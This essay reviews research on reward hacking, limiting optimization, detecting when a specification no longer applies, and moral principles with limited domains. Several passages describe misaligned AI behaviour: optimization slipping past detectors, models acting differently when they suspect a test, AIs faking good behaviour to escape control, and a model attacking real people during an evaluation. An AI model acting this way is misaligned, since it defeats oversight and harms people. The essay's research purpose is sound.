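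One drawback is that someone has to answer the requests for help, although Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that these become rare over time. Staying close to human behaviour may also prevent a system from finding the best superhuman solutions. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator, even approximately, for a large model. The imitator would also need a way to detect when its hypotheses disagree, which is similar to detecting unfamiliar cases.

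### Some optimization is better than none

The Goldilocks theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a reason to accept these drawbacks. It starts with a base policy that chooses at random among the plans that look best to someone who knows nothing about the particular world or about true value. The theorem states that, however little information a proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy within that limit will do better on average than the base policy when optimized by the right amount under a KL penalty. It requires only that some of the plans the base policy chooses among can turn out better than others.

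The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of true value plus random noise. As pressure rises from zero, true value at first increases at a rate equal to that multiple times the average variance in true value among the plans. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of pressure must help.

The improvement may be tiny. Suppose the base policy chooses equally between a plan worth 1 and a plan worth 0, so the variance is 0.25, and the proxy equals noise plus a tenth of the true value. With β = 10, optimization raises the average true value by about 0.1 × 0.25 / 10, or 0.0025.

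The theorem does not establish where the improvement ends, because its proof uses only the slope at zero pressure, and two proxies with the same slope could have very different peaks. It also establishes only that a suitable proxy exists. A developer whose proxy is negatively correlated with true value would do harm from the first step of optimization.

### Values that guide a search

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects to an assumption behind much of this work, that an AI system will look for whatever scores highest under its specification. Turner compares two children. One wants to do whatever their mother would judge to be hard work, and the other wants to work hard. The first child has a reason to look for ways to fool the mother, so her judgement has to be right about every plan the child might think of. The second has no such reason, and an occasional mistake about what counts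 as hard work does little damage.

In Turner's view, human values resemble the second case. Someone who likes sweets has many habits and impulses that lead to eating them, and could lose several of these and still like sweets. These habits and impulses affect which plans the person considers, but nothing in the person's mind searches for the plan that would excite them most strongly.

Turner applies this to an AI that wants to make diamonds. Some possible plan would mislead the AI into greatly overestimating how many diamonds the plan would produce. A system that searches for the highest estimate will tend to find that plan. A system that wants diamonds and understands its own weaknesses can predict that such a search would produce few diamonds, so it works on better manufacturing methods. It may still overrate a plan by accident, but it isn't searching for plans it overrates.

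If Turner is right, a system's values could be approximately correct without being safe to maximize. This fits Carlsmith's suggestion that an AI can use honesty to reject bad plans without searching for the most honest plan.

The difficulty is getting those values into the system. Turner proposes starting with a model that already understands the world and rewarding it for collecting diamonds. That reward is also a proxy, and training selects for behaviour that scores highly on it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training language models against a reward model made their answers worse, even though the language models didn't need to plan how to exploit the reward model's errors. Turner's distinction is about what a system does with values it already has, so developers would still need to limit optimization during training.

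A system that avoids fooling itself protects only its own values. In an exchange Turner reproduces, another researcher argues that, from people's point of view, such a system may still be looking for places where its values differ from theirs. Turner replies that a child who prefers mocha to a parent's latte isn't searching for disagreements with the parent. But Turner accepts that an AI that valued paperclips and cared nothing for people would systematically choose plans that are bad for them.

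## Can an AI system tell when its specification no longer applies?

An AI system that could recognize unfamiliar cases would lose less by limiting optimization, because it could optimize freely where its specification is reliable and hold back elsewhere. Physical theories sometimes give an impossible result, such as an infinite speed, when applied outside their domain, which shows that they no longer apply. Value specifications seldom produce such a clear sign of failure. A reward model gives every string of text a score, and the score of a badly overrated answer looks ordinary. The system therefore has to detect the failure from something other than the score, such as the circumstances in which people wrote the specification or a comparison between several specifications.

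### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to encounter dirt paths and grass, and she wants it to avoid the grass where possible. In use, the robot also encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive into it.

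Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, given the situations she had in mind. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in those situations. The probability that Alice writes a particular reward is proportional to

e^(b × true value of the behaviour that this reward produces in the design environment),

where b is larger for more skilful designers. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate for the true reward.

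Suppose the design environment has two equally long routes, one over dirt and one across two squares of grass. A square of grass is truly worth either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and dirt is worth 0. Alice can write either value for grass, and she writes −1, which sends the robot over the dirt. If −1 is the true value, writing +1 would have sent the robot across the grass for a total of −2, so with b = 1 Alice writes −1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88%. If +1 is the true value, she writes −1 only 12% of the time. Her choice therefore raises the probability that grass is bad from 50% to 88%.

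The robot learns nothing about lava from the same calculation, because the design environment contains none. Every possible value for lava leads to the same behaviour there, so the probabilities of those values don't change. The robot can use this remaining uncertainty as a sign that its specification no longer applies.

The system also needs a way to act on the signal. Maximizing the average reward over all the candidates would ignore the uncertainty, because it is the same as planning with a single average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidates and have the robot choose the route whose worst-case reward is highest. The candidates then need a common zero point, because otherwise a candidate whose values were all 100 lower would always be the worst case, even if it ranked the routes the same way. In their tests, the best zero point was the robot's typical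 behaviour in the design environment, which makes that behaviour the default when the robot is uncertain.

### Lava on the test map

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on grid maps. The design map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could identify lava, but the written reward gave lava a random value. A robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally.

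Another version imitated reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square of the design map, but on the test map some squares registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The literal robot sometimes went to those squares. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors detected, because Alice's reward gave it no reason to trust one sensor over the other.

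In the hardest version, which was also more realistic, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, and nobody told it that lava existed. The researchers fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, with values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot still tended to avoid lava, because many formulas fit the familiar terrain about equally well but give lava very different values. The robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of those labels, which removed much of the evidence that the square was unfamiliar.

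A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. Almost every real situation is new in some respect, so a robot that distrusted all novelty would rarely act. The method also fails if none of the candidate rewards resembles the true one. For instance, if the robot represented terrain only by its levels of red, green and blue, probably no linear formula would capture what Alice wants.

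The robot could ask Alice instead of avoiding everything new. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that asks the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the comparisons that should be most informative. It did substantially better than the original method in test environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the system combines them as evidence of the intended reward. Both methods gather evidence about more situations, but a designer who has never imagined lava can provide evidence about it only if the system asks.

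### Disagreement among reward models

Developers can get a similar signal from an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. All the models have to fit the training data, but they can disagree elsewhere, so widely different scores suggest that an answer is unfamiliar. This invented example shows three ways to combine the scores of five models.

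| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 6.0 | 1.2 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Averaging ranks the second answer above the good one. The two cautious methods correct this ranking, but none of the three methods detects the error that all five models share.

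Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these methods against a gold model with 7 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in random seed. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human judges. With either cautious method, the gold score never fell during best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers. It ended about 30% higher than with a typical single reward model, and about 75% higher when the comparisons were noisy. With noisy comparisons, simple averaging still led to overoptimization.

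Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of strength 0.01 eliminated it with little loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times stronger, which considerably limited its performance.

Ensembles don't have to take much computation. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three separate output layers did about as well as three complete reward models.

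In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two reward models made from different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time. Disagreement also grew as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, as a useful signal of breakdown should.

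Reward models from the same starting model agreed more than those from different ones and tended to overrate the same answers. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a larger reward model scored the summary chosen by best-of-n higher than one from the base policy. The figure was 85.3% when best-of-n used a single reward model, 87.3% when it used an ensemble from one starting model, and 90% when it used an ensemble from five.

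Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about 50% of answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble scored their quality. When it scored their factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, perhaps because a summary that states less is less likely to contain an error.

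Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extend the same pattern in the same way. Agreement among the models is therefore weak evidence that a case is safe, even though disagreement is good evidence that it is unfamiliar.

Coste and colleagues' results may look better partly because of their choice of judge. Their ensembles used a single starting model, which Eisenstein and colleagues found less effective, but their judge was a gold model that may share the ensemble's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar bias in their own work, where a judge trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble detected less reward hacking than a separate language model did.

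*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later attempts to solve this problem. One method averages the parameters of several reward models, which makes scores more reliable on unfamiliar answers. Another slightly adjusts each model in an ensemble throughout the network, which works better than changing only the output layer. Others route different prompts to different specialized parts of a reward model. However, averaging parameters leaves a developer with one model and one score, which removes the disagreement that could have served as a warning that the score might be wrong.

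### How selection gets past a detector

Suppose again that one answer in 10,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score, and that a detector catches 99% of them. Then only one answer in a million is both bad and undetected. The table shows how often best-of-n returns a bad answer if it discards everything the detector flags.

| Answers sampled | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
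| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The detector allows 100 times as many samples for the same risk, which is very useful if the developer stops there. With enough samples, however, the search finds the bad answers that the detector misses. Nothing in the system has to understand the detector or try to evade it for this to happen, because selection for high scores picks from the overrated answers that remain.

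Training can have the same effect. If a developer subtracts an ensemble's disagreement from the reward, the result is a new proxy, and the policy learns to produce answers that all the models overrate, such as the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. A developer can avoid this by keeping the detector out of the reward and using it only to decide when to stop or ask a person. But a developer who discards every run that sets off the detector and tries again is also selecting for runs that get past it.

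Eisenstein and colleagues recommend detectors that measure how far an answer is from the training data, because these don't depend on models disagreeing. But choosing a measure of distance that ignores harmless changes is difficult. A strict detector would flag many excellent answers just because they were unusual, and loosening it would let more errors through.

### When concepts come apart

The reward models in an ensemble can also agree because they all rely on a concept that no longer fits. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, points out that people state goals using concepts from their model of the world. Nobody can define "human" or "suffering" in terms of atoms, but the instruction "prevent human suffering" is still clear in ordinary cases because the features we associate with being human nearly always occur together.

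The concept of death is a historical example. Before mechanical ventilators, a person's heartbeat and brain function stopped within minutes of each other, so doctors rarely had to decide which one determined death. Ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and under the old concept it was unclear whether such a patient was dead.

When an agent moves to a new model of the world with new features, goals stated in the old terms may no longer be well defined. Armstrong calls this "model splintering". Future cases might include an imperfect computer copy of a person's mind, or a human-like mind designed to have inhuman preferences. A specification that protects humans wouldn't clearly cover either.

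Armstrong thinks AI systems need value generalisation, the ability to extend goals sensibly to a new model of the world. On this view, Goodhart's law is a failure to extend a proxy from the environment where people defined it to one where a system optimizes it. An AI that could generalise values as well as people do wouldn't need an exact definition of everything we care about, and a short list of principles might be enough.

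Armstrong's account suggests a more specific warning sign than general unfamiliarity. A system could track several features that normally occur together, such as heartbeat and brain function, and ask people for guidance when some appear without the others. The robot with two sensors did something similar, but it avoided the doubtful squares instead of asking about them.

However, the system also needs judgement about values to ask well. A list of where every atom will be is accurate but useless, so the system has to decide which facts matter. It also has to avoid manipulating the person who answers. Armstrong gives the example of an AI that tells a parent to act immediately or their child will die. This puts enormous pressure on the parent. The parent would want the warning if it were true, but wouldn't want the AI to have created the danger or let it develop. A rule against pressure would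 have to distinguish these cases.

Armstrong argues that no approach to AI safety can succeed without some value generalisation. Narrower safeguards work to some extent. For example, an AI made indifferent to being switched off wouldn't try to stop people from pressing the off button, but it might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin. Armstrong's general claim rests on examples like this one rather than experiments, so it is less well supported than the narrower claim that concepts which usually go together can stop doing so in new situations.

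### From safe tests to dangerous use

Even if a system recognizes unfamiliar cases and acts cautiously in every test, developers still have to infer what it will do in cases they can't test. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a real opportunity to escape human control. Developers can train and test an AI only on safe inputs, because they might not be able to recover from a failure on a dangerous one. The AI's good behaviour therefore has to carry over to dangerous inputs on the first try.

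More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem. If an AI behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, a developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.1% of the time, but only in situations like those tested. A dangerous input differs from all those situations because it offers the AI a chance to gain power.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why the inference is harder. Even in a safe test, developers may be unable to tell whether an AI is behaving well, for example when they can't check whether it is being honest. They may also recognize bad behaviour but not know how to train it away. Some situations are impossible to create in advance, such as a world in which someone has really cured cancer. An AI may behave well in tests to hide what it would do later, and researchers understand too little about how it works internally to rule this out. Safe tests also become scarcer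 as AIs become more capable, since even a conversation with an AI that is extremely good at manipulation could be dangerous.

Carlsmith sees some hope of inferring how an AI will behave on dangerous inputs from how it behaves on safe ones. People can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them, even if the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the Moon on the first attempt. Developers can also run far more controlled experiments on an AI than psychologists can on a person, and the AI only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually receives. Carlsmith argues that if an AI follows instructions on safe inputs and isn't faking, getting it to do the same on dangerous ones becomes much easier.

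Recent models make it harder to establish that a test shows ordinary behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that help people oversee models are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

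A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one that doesn't. Suppose a model behaved perfectly in 1,000 tests, but mentioned suspecting a test in 960 of them. If its suspicions had no effect on its behaviour, a developer could be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time in similar situations. But if it always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the other 40 cases provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't, and the limit rises to about 7%. Even those 40 might not help, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

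The 96% figure alone doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth. The model might also suspect a test in ordinary use, in which case its good behaviour could carry over. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes the same distinction between recognizing a test and acting differently because of it. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during its own behavioural tests. In 43% of transcripts, a judge model found evidence that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

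A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulations of the situation, in which the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model failed to recognize that instructions that made sense inside the exercise no longer applied.

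Better recognition might not have prevented the attacks. Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

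## Can moral theories be treated as approximations with limited domains?

A system that detects unfamiliar cases needs a description of the cases its specification was meant to cover. Many principles in written specifications, such as telling the truth and keeping promises, come from ordinary morality. If moral theories had limited domains of validity, as effective theories in physics do, specification writers could state those limits along with the principles.

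Consequentialism is the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Deontology is the view that some actions, such as torturing an innocent person, are wrong in themselves, even if they lead to a greater good. Virtue ethics starts from character, and on this view people should cultivate traits such as honesty. Philosophers usually treat the three as rivals.

### Rules and virtues for people with limited foresight

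Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that deontology and virtue ethics are effective theories of consequentialism. On this view, they are approximations that suit people who can foresee few of the consequences of their actions.

Calculating consequences works well when there are few options and the results are fairly predictable, as when a paramedic decides which casualty to treat first. Most decisions are harder to make this way, whereas a rule such as "don't lie" takes little thought to apply, and other people can check whether someone has followed it. Kulveit adds that anyone with a clever argument for breaking a sensible rule is probably more confused than they think.

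The case for virtues is about delegation. Someone whose car makes strange noises usually can't tell a mechanic what to do. Even the goal is hard to state, because a reckless mechanic could stop the noise by removing the part of the brake that causes it. It is easier to look for an honest, careful mechanic. Kulveit argues that people are in the same position with their future selves, who will make nearly all their later decisions. Breaking a promise affects the promisee, but it also affects the character of the person who makes the next decision, and that may matter more.

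A small invented calculation shows how a rule could emerge from consequentialism. Suppose breaking a promise has an average effect of −1, and the true effect varies around that average along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Breaking a promise then does good in about 16% of cases. A person can only estimate the effect, with an error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. If the estimate is E, Bayes' rule gives an expected effect of

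(E − s²) / (1 + s²),

so it is best to break a promise only when E is greater than s². The table compares this cautious policy with acting on the raw estimate. Always keeping promises scores zero.

| Error s | Average result of breaking whenever E is above 0 | Average result of breaking only when E is above s² | Promises broken under the cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 16% |
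| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.059 | 13% |
| 1 | −0.020 | 0.025 | 8% |
| 2 | −0.166 | 0.002 | 1.3% |

When s is 1, people who trust their raw estimates already do worse than people who never break a promise. When s is 2, the apparent benefit has to exceed 4 before breaking one is worthwhile. The cautious policy is close to what Kulveit calls "non-fanatical deontology", which means following the rule unless the case against it is overwhelming. The result depends on knowing that broken promises usually do harm and roughly how unreliable the estimates are. If people also tend to overestimate the benefits of what they already want to do, the threshold should be higher.

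### Three comparisons with physics

Kulveit compares the moral theories to physics theories that people use side by side. Quantum mechanics describes molecules better than Newton's laws do, yet scientists often simulate large molecules with essentially Newtonian equations because a quantum calculation would take far too much computing. Newton's laws give the most accurate results possible with the computing available. Similarly, rules and virtues may be the best guide available to someone with ten minutes to decide.

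Physicists use relativity to calculate small corrections to Newton's law. The moral counterpart would be to keep promises by default and consider consequences when the stakes are unusually high.

In other cases, the simpler theory is a limiting case of a fuller one, and the fuller one shows where the simpler one is safe. In the promise example, the best policy gets closer to never breaking a promise as the error s grows, and when s is 3 it breaks fewer than one in a thousand. The rule's domain therefore depends on s, although nobody has measured s for real promises.

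Philosophers often test moral theories with extreme cases. In a familiar one, a murderer comes to the door and asks where your friend is hiding. If lying is always wrong, you mustn't lie to the murderer, and many people think this refutes the rule. Kulveit suggests that such cases instead call for a correction to the rule or mark the edge of its domain, as Mercury's orbit did for Newton's theory.

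This is a sensible way to treat a rule that works well in ordinary life, but Kulveit doesn't treat consequentialism the same way. When a calculation of consequences conflicts with a sensible rule, Kulveit takes the conflict as a sign that the calculation left something out. One example is an organizer who divides time among people according to how likely each is to become a committed supporter. The plan looks efficient only if one ignores that many of those people would refuse to talk if they knew the reason. The diagnosis is convincing here, but if every counterexample counts as evidence of a mistake in the calculation, none can show that consequentialism itself has a limited domain.

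Kulveit also concedes that the links between moral theories are much less developed than those in physics, where many effective theories can be derived as limits of stronger ones. But physicists, too, often rely on unstated judgement about which model to use and what to ignore.

### Choosing a theory by the scale of the problem

A related proposal is to choose a moral theory by the scale of the problem. Students who calculate how a ball rolls down a slope use classical mechanics, even though quantum mechanics is more fundamental. Similarly, virtue ethics or deontology might be the right theory for daily life or for organizing a society, even if the more fundamental theory is utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total well-being.

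The predictability of an action's results is a better guide than its scale to when calculation will fail, though scale is easier to observe. A campaign to steer young people into engineering because the world may need more engineers in ten years could affect thousands of lives, and nobody can predict its results well. A choice between two medicines for one patient is small, and its results may be quite predictable. Kulveit would recommend rules and virtues for the campaign because its consequences are uncertain, whatever its size.

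One critic of the scale proposal worries that it would protect unexamined customs. For example, people spend hundreds of dollars on holiday presents for friends who give them similar presents in return, when the money could relieve serious suffering. Defenders say that presents maintain trust, but the critic sees little evidence for this. The objection is fair, because people have checked that classical mechanics gives the right answer for the ball, but they often just assume that a custom is useful.

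Another critic replied that utilitarians already have a place for rules. They distinguish standards, which explain why actions are right or wrong, from guides, which help people decide what to do (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, 2016). In the stock market, "buy low and sell high" explains success but is useless as advice, while "have a diversified portfolio" is a good guide. Most utilitarians regard "keep your promises" as a guide. The advocate of choosing by scale answered that nobody calls classical mechanics "quantum mechanics with some heuristics", and that virtue ethics also deserves study in its own right.

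### Promises that other duties can outweigh

Philosophers studied the limits of moral principles long before anyone compared them with effective theories. Knoks gives a typical problem in *Moral Principles*. You have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you see a child drowning in a shallow pond. If you stop to help, you will miss the dinner, so you can't follow both "keep your promises" and "help those in need." Ordinary logic makes this worse, because a contradiction implies every claim, including that you ought to do any act at all.

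W. D. Ross answered in 1930 that each principle describes a prima facie duty, a consideration that always counts for or against an action but doesn't settle the matter alone. Your promise counts in favour of going to dinner, but the child's danger counts more heavily in favour of stopping, so you ought to stop. The promise still matters, which is why you owe your friend an explanation. Ross compared duties to forces such as gravity, which always pulls on a body, though the body's motion depends on all the forces acting on it.

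A prima facie duty isn't an effective theory. Its domain has no boundary, because a promise counts in every case, and it can't predict the final verdict until someone weighs it against the other duties. Ross gave no formula for this weighing and left it to judgement.

### Promises with exceptions built in

If a mugger makes you promise to bring more money tomorrow, many people would say you have no reason at all to bring it. Väyrynen's *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* proposes a form of principle that allows for such exceptions. Applied to promises, the principle would be that a promise is always a reason to do what you promised, provided that the case has whatever property makes promises reasons. Väyrynen calls this property the normative basis.

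Which promises are exceptions depends on why promises bind. If promises matter because they give the other person a right to decide what you will do, a promise to a mugger gives you no reason to act, because the mugger gains no such right. If they matter because they sustain a useful practice of trust, the promise to the mugger counts only if breaking it would damage that practice. In both cases, the exceptional promises don't bind because they lack the property that makes ordinary promises bind.

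Threats don't always create an exception to the duty to keep promises. If someone threatens force to make a ruler promise not to invade a neighbouring country, the ruler may still have a moral reason to keep the promise. An account of why promises bind might handle this case correctly, but a list of exceptions that included "promises made under threat" would not.

Väyrynen's principles can be true even if most cases are exceptions. An albino raven doesn't disprove "ravens are black", and "lying is wrong" could be a true principle even if few actual lies were wrong. People therefore can't find a principle's domain by counting how often it holds. They need a further moral theory to find the boundary, because the principle doesn't identify the basis. Similarly, the corrected version of Newton's law includes a length at which it fails, but physicists have to measure that length.

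The drowning child need not be an exception of this kind, because your friend still has a claim on you, which the child's need outweighs. But one could also write the rule as "keep your promise to dine unless a child needs help". Knoks built formal models of both approaches and proved that the one with weights is equivalent to part of the one with "unless" clauses, so the approaches are more similar than they look, at least in these simple models. One practical difference is that a complete list of "unless" clauses might be extremely long.

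### Promises under normal conditions

Mark Lance and Margaret Little argue that moral generalizations hold under privileged conditions, and they draw their examples from outside ethics. As Levine explains, very few fish eggs turn into fish, but turning into a fish is what a fish egg does unless something intervenes. The eggs that become fish are the privileged cases, however rare. On this account, promises bind under the conditions that reveal what promising is. People who understand promises recognize that a promise made as a bluff in a card game is a deviation from those conditions.

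Tsu (2009), in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie*, objects that the comparison with fish eggs fails. A biologist can protect eggs from predators and pollution and watch them develop, but there is no "moral laboratory" in which to observe a lie without a liar, a motive, a victim or any consequences, or to isolate a promise in the same way.

Tsu also argues that people could treat different conditions as privileged. In Tsu's example, the inhabitants of a watery Atlantis regard wet conditions, where matches don't light, as privileged. When they visit a desert, they know that conditions are unusual and that matches will light, so they never waste one. Their behaviour is as sensible as ours, so success in lighting matches can't show which conditions are privileged. If "privileged" just means "the conditions in which lying is wrong", then "lying is wrong in privileged conditions"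 is true but useless.

Lance and Little's best answer is probably that one label explains more than the other. We understand a bluff as borrowing the form of a promise, but nobody could understand ordinary promises as failed bluffs. This is a reason to treat the ordinary case as basic, but it doesn't give us a quantity, like the angle of a pendulum, that measures how far a case is from normal.

Ordinary language makes these boundaries easy to miss. Sentences such as "tigers have stripes" are generics, which can be true despite exceptions, and generics differ in how many exceptions they allow. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true although most mosquitoes don't, while "bishops move diagonally" has no exceptions in chess. *Moral principles as generics* argues that moral principles vary in the same way. "Promises should be kept" therefore has the same grammatical form whether its exceptions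 are rare or common. Lerner (2013) argues that people accept false universal principles because they mistake them for true generic ones.

### Doing without principles

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, doubts that there are any principles whose boundaries we need to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of the view is that moral thought doesn't depend on moral principles, though there may be some.

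Dancy's main argument is that a feature can be a reason for an action in one case, no reason in another, and a reason against it in a third. The same is true of reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy also considers a case where you have promised not to keep your next three promises. The next promise you make might then be no reason to do what you promised, or even a reason not to.

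Defenders of principles can add conditions, saying that a promise is a reason to act if the promised act isn't immoral, if nobody extracted the promise by force, and so on. Dancy replies that this process has no obvious end, and that it confuses reasons with the conditions that allow them to be reasons. The promise is a reason to act, while the absence of force only allows it to be one and doesn't itself favour doing anything. A complete list of conditions would guarantee that the case contained a reason, but people can recognize the reason without that guarantee.

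If Dancy is right, no short list of measurable quantities can define the domain of "promises should be kept", because any feature of a new case might change how the promise affects what someone should do. People can still learn from experience which features to look for and how they might matter, but they can't be certain that a feature will matter in the same way again.

Critics reply that reasons can depend on context and still follow a pattern. Kant, for example, arguably held that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law and counts for nothing otherwise, so the reason varies according to a rule that can be stated. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge go further and argue that nobody could judge new cases reliably unless a finite number of factors affected moral reasons in regular ways. Their opponents answer that people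 acquire other kinds of knowledge without principles, and that even wise people may fail in completely new circumstances.

*Turning on Default Reasons* adds that particularism threatens to "flatten the moral landscape". If anything can be a reason in a suitable context, pain seems to have no deeper connection with morality than the colour of a shoelace. Particularists can say that pain is a reason by default and shoelace colour isn't, but the paper argues that most versions of this distinction are either implausible or too weak to help. This seems a serious problem for the strongest form of particularism, because promises and pain matter in a wide range of cases and a moral theory should explain why.

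### Moral theories as models

Some philosophers now describe moral theories as models, which needn't be true of everything to be useful. Roussos (2022), in *Modelling in Normative Ethics*, argues that much existing work in ethics is already modelling. Studying duties of reciprocity separately from all other moral considerations is like ignoring friction in physics. A model serves a particular purpose, so two models that conflict may both be worth keeping. Roussos applies this to population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people. Several theorems there show that no theory can satisfy every condition that seems plausible, and Roussos argues that modelling changes how we should understand their significance for ethics as a whole. Bykvist and Roussos (2025), in *A plea for modelling in ethics*, recommend that moral philosophers use modelling more widely.

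Colyvan (2013) argues similarly in *Idealisations in normative models* that many supposed norms of rationality in logic and decision theory may be simplifications that make the work easier, like the assumption in fluid mechanics that a liquid can't be compressed. If so, a person who doesn't assign an exact probability to every event may not be irrational for that reason.

Statistical modelling also suggests a reason not to revise a principle after every counterexample. A curve that passes through every data point often predicts new points badly because it fits the noise as well as the pattern. Powers argues in *Moral Overfitting* that moral philosophers risk the same mistake. If some of our judgements about strange promises are wrong, a principle with an exception to fit each judgement will reproduce our errors. A simpler principle that conflicts with a few of our judgements may give the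 right answer more often in new cases.

But models don't remove the need for the judgement that particularists emphasize. In *The morals of model-making*, Sterrett compares a proposal to respond to climate change by spraying sulfate particles into the air with two historical uses of the insecticide DDT, one successful and one disastrous, and concludes that the proposal resembles the disastrous one. Such comparisons require seeing which resemblances matter, a skill Sterrett likens to moral perception as particularists describe it.

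### When a model assumes away what matters

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes abstraction, which leaves some features out, from idealization, which assumes something false, usually something flattering. For example, an account of promises that doesn't mention the parties' relative power is abstract, and it can still apply to a promise between an employer and a desperate worker. If the account assumes that the parties are equally free to refuse, it is idealized, and it may be false of the promises that most need examination.

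Charles Mills made a related objection to theories of justice that begin by imagining a society without a history of oppression. These theories offer little guidance on what people in a society shaped by racism should do about it, and Mills thought this omission serves the interests of people who are already privileged. He accepted that every model leaves something out, but objected that these models leave out the main facts. An engineer can ignore the compressibility of water in a pipe because its effect is tiny, but nobody has shown this to be true of racism's effect on justice.

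Hardman and Hutchinson (2023), in *Whose models?*, object to moral modelling in general. Ecologists who model the fish in a pond agree beforehand on what is relevant to the population's size. In ethics, what is relevant is often the question in dispute, so choosing a model may settle it without anyone noticing. They recommend studying real situations in medicine directly, and compare people who prefer models to an archaeologist who refuses a ride in a time machine to the civilization under study.

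The best reply is that nobody can attend to everything in a real situation either. A doctor who describes a case has already chosen what to mention. With a model, critics can at least see the assumptions, change one, and check whether the conclusion still holds. In the promise example, a critic could replace the equal parties with an employer and a worker. But this helps only if somebody suspects that the assumption matters, and the people who build a model may be the least likely to suspect it. Comparing several models doesn't help much if they all share the same omission.

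### Is consequentialism the deeper theory?

Deontologists have a more basic objection to Kulveit's proposal. They deny that their view approximates anything. For Kant, the moral law is the deepest explanation of why actions are right or wrong. Breaking a promise wrongs the person who relied on it, and would do so even if everyone could foresee all the consequences. Virtue ethicists similarly regard the virtues as basic and resist explaining them by their results.

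The table of promises shows that the consequentialist and the deontologist really do disagree. With no prediction error, the consequentialist breaks 16% of promises, some for very small gains. A deontologist would say that better foresight doesn't release anyone from a promise. So the two agree when foresight is poor and diverge as it improves, which would matter for an agent that could predict much better than people do.

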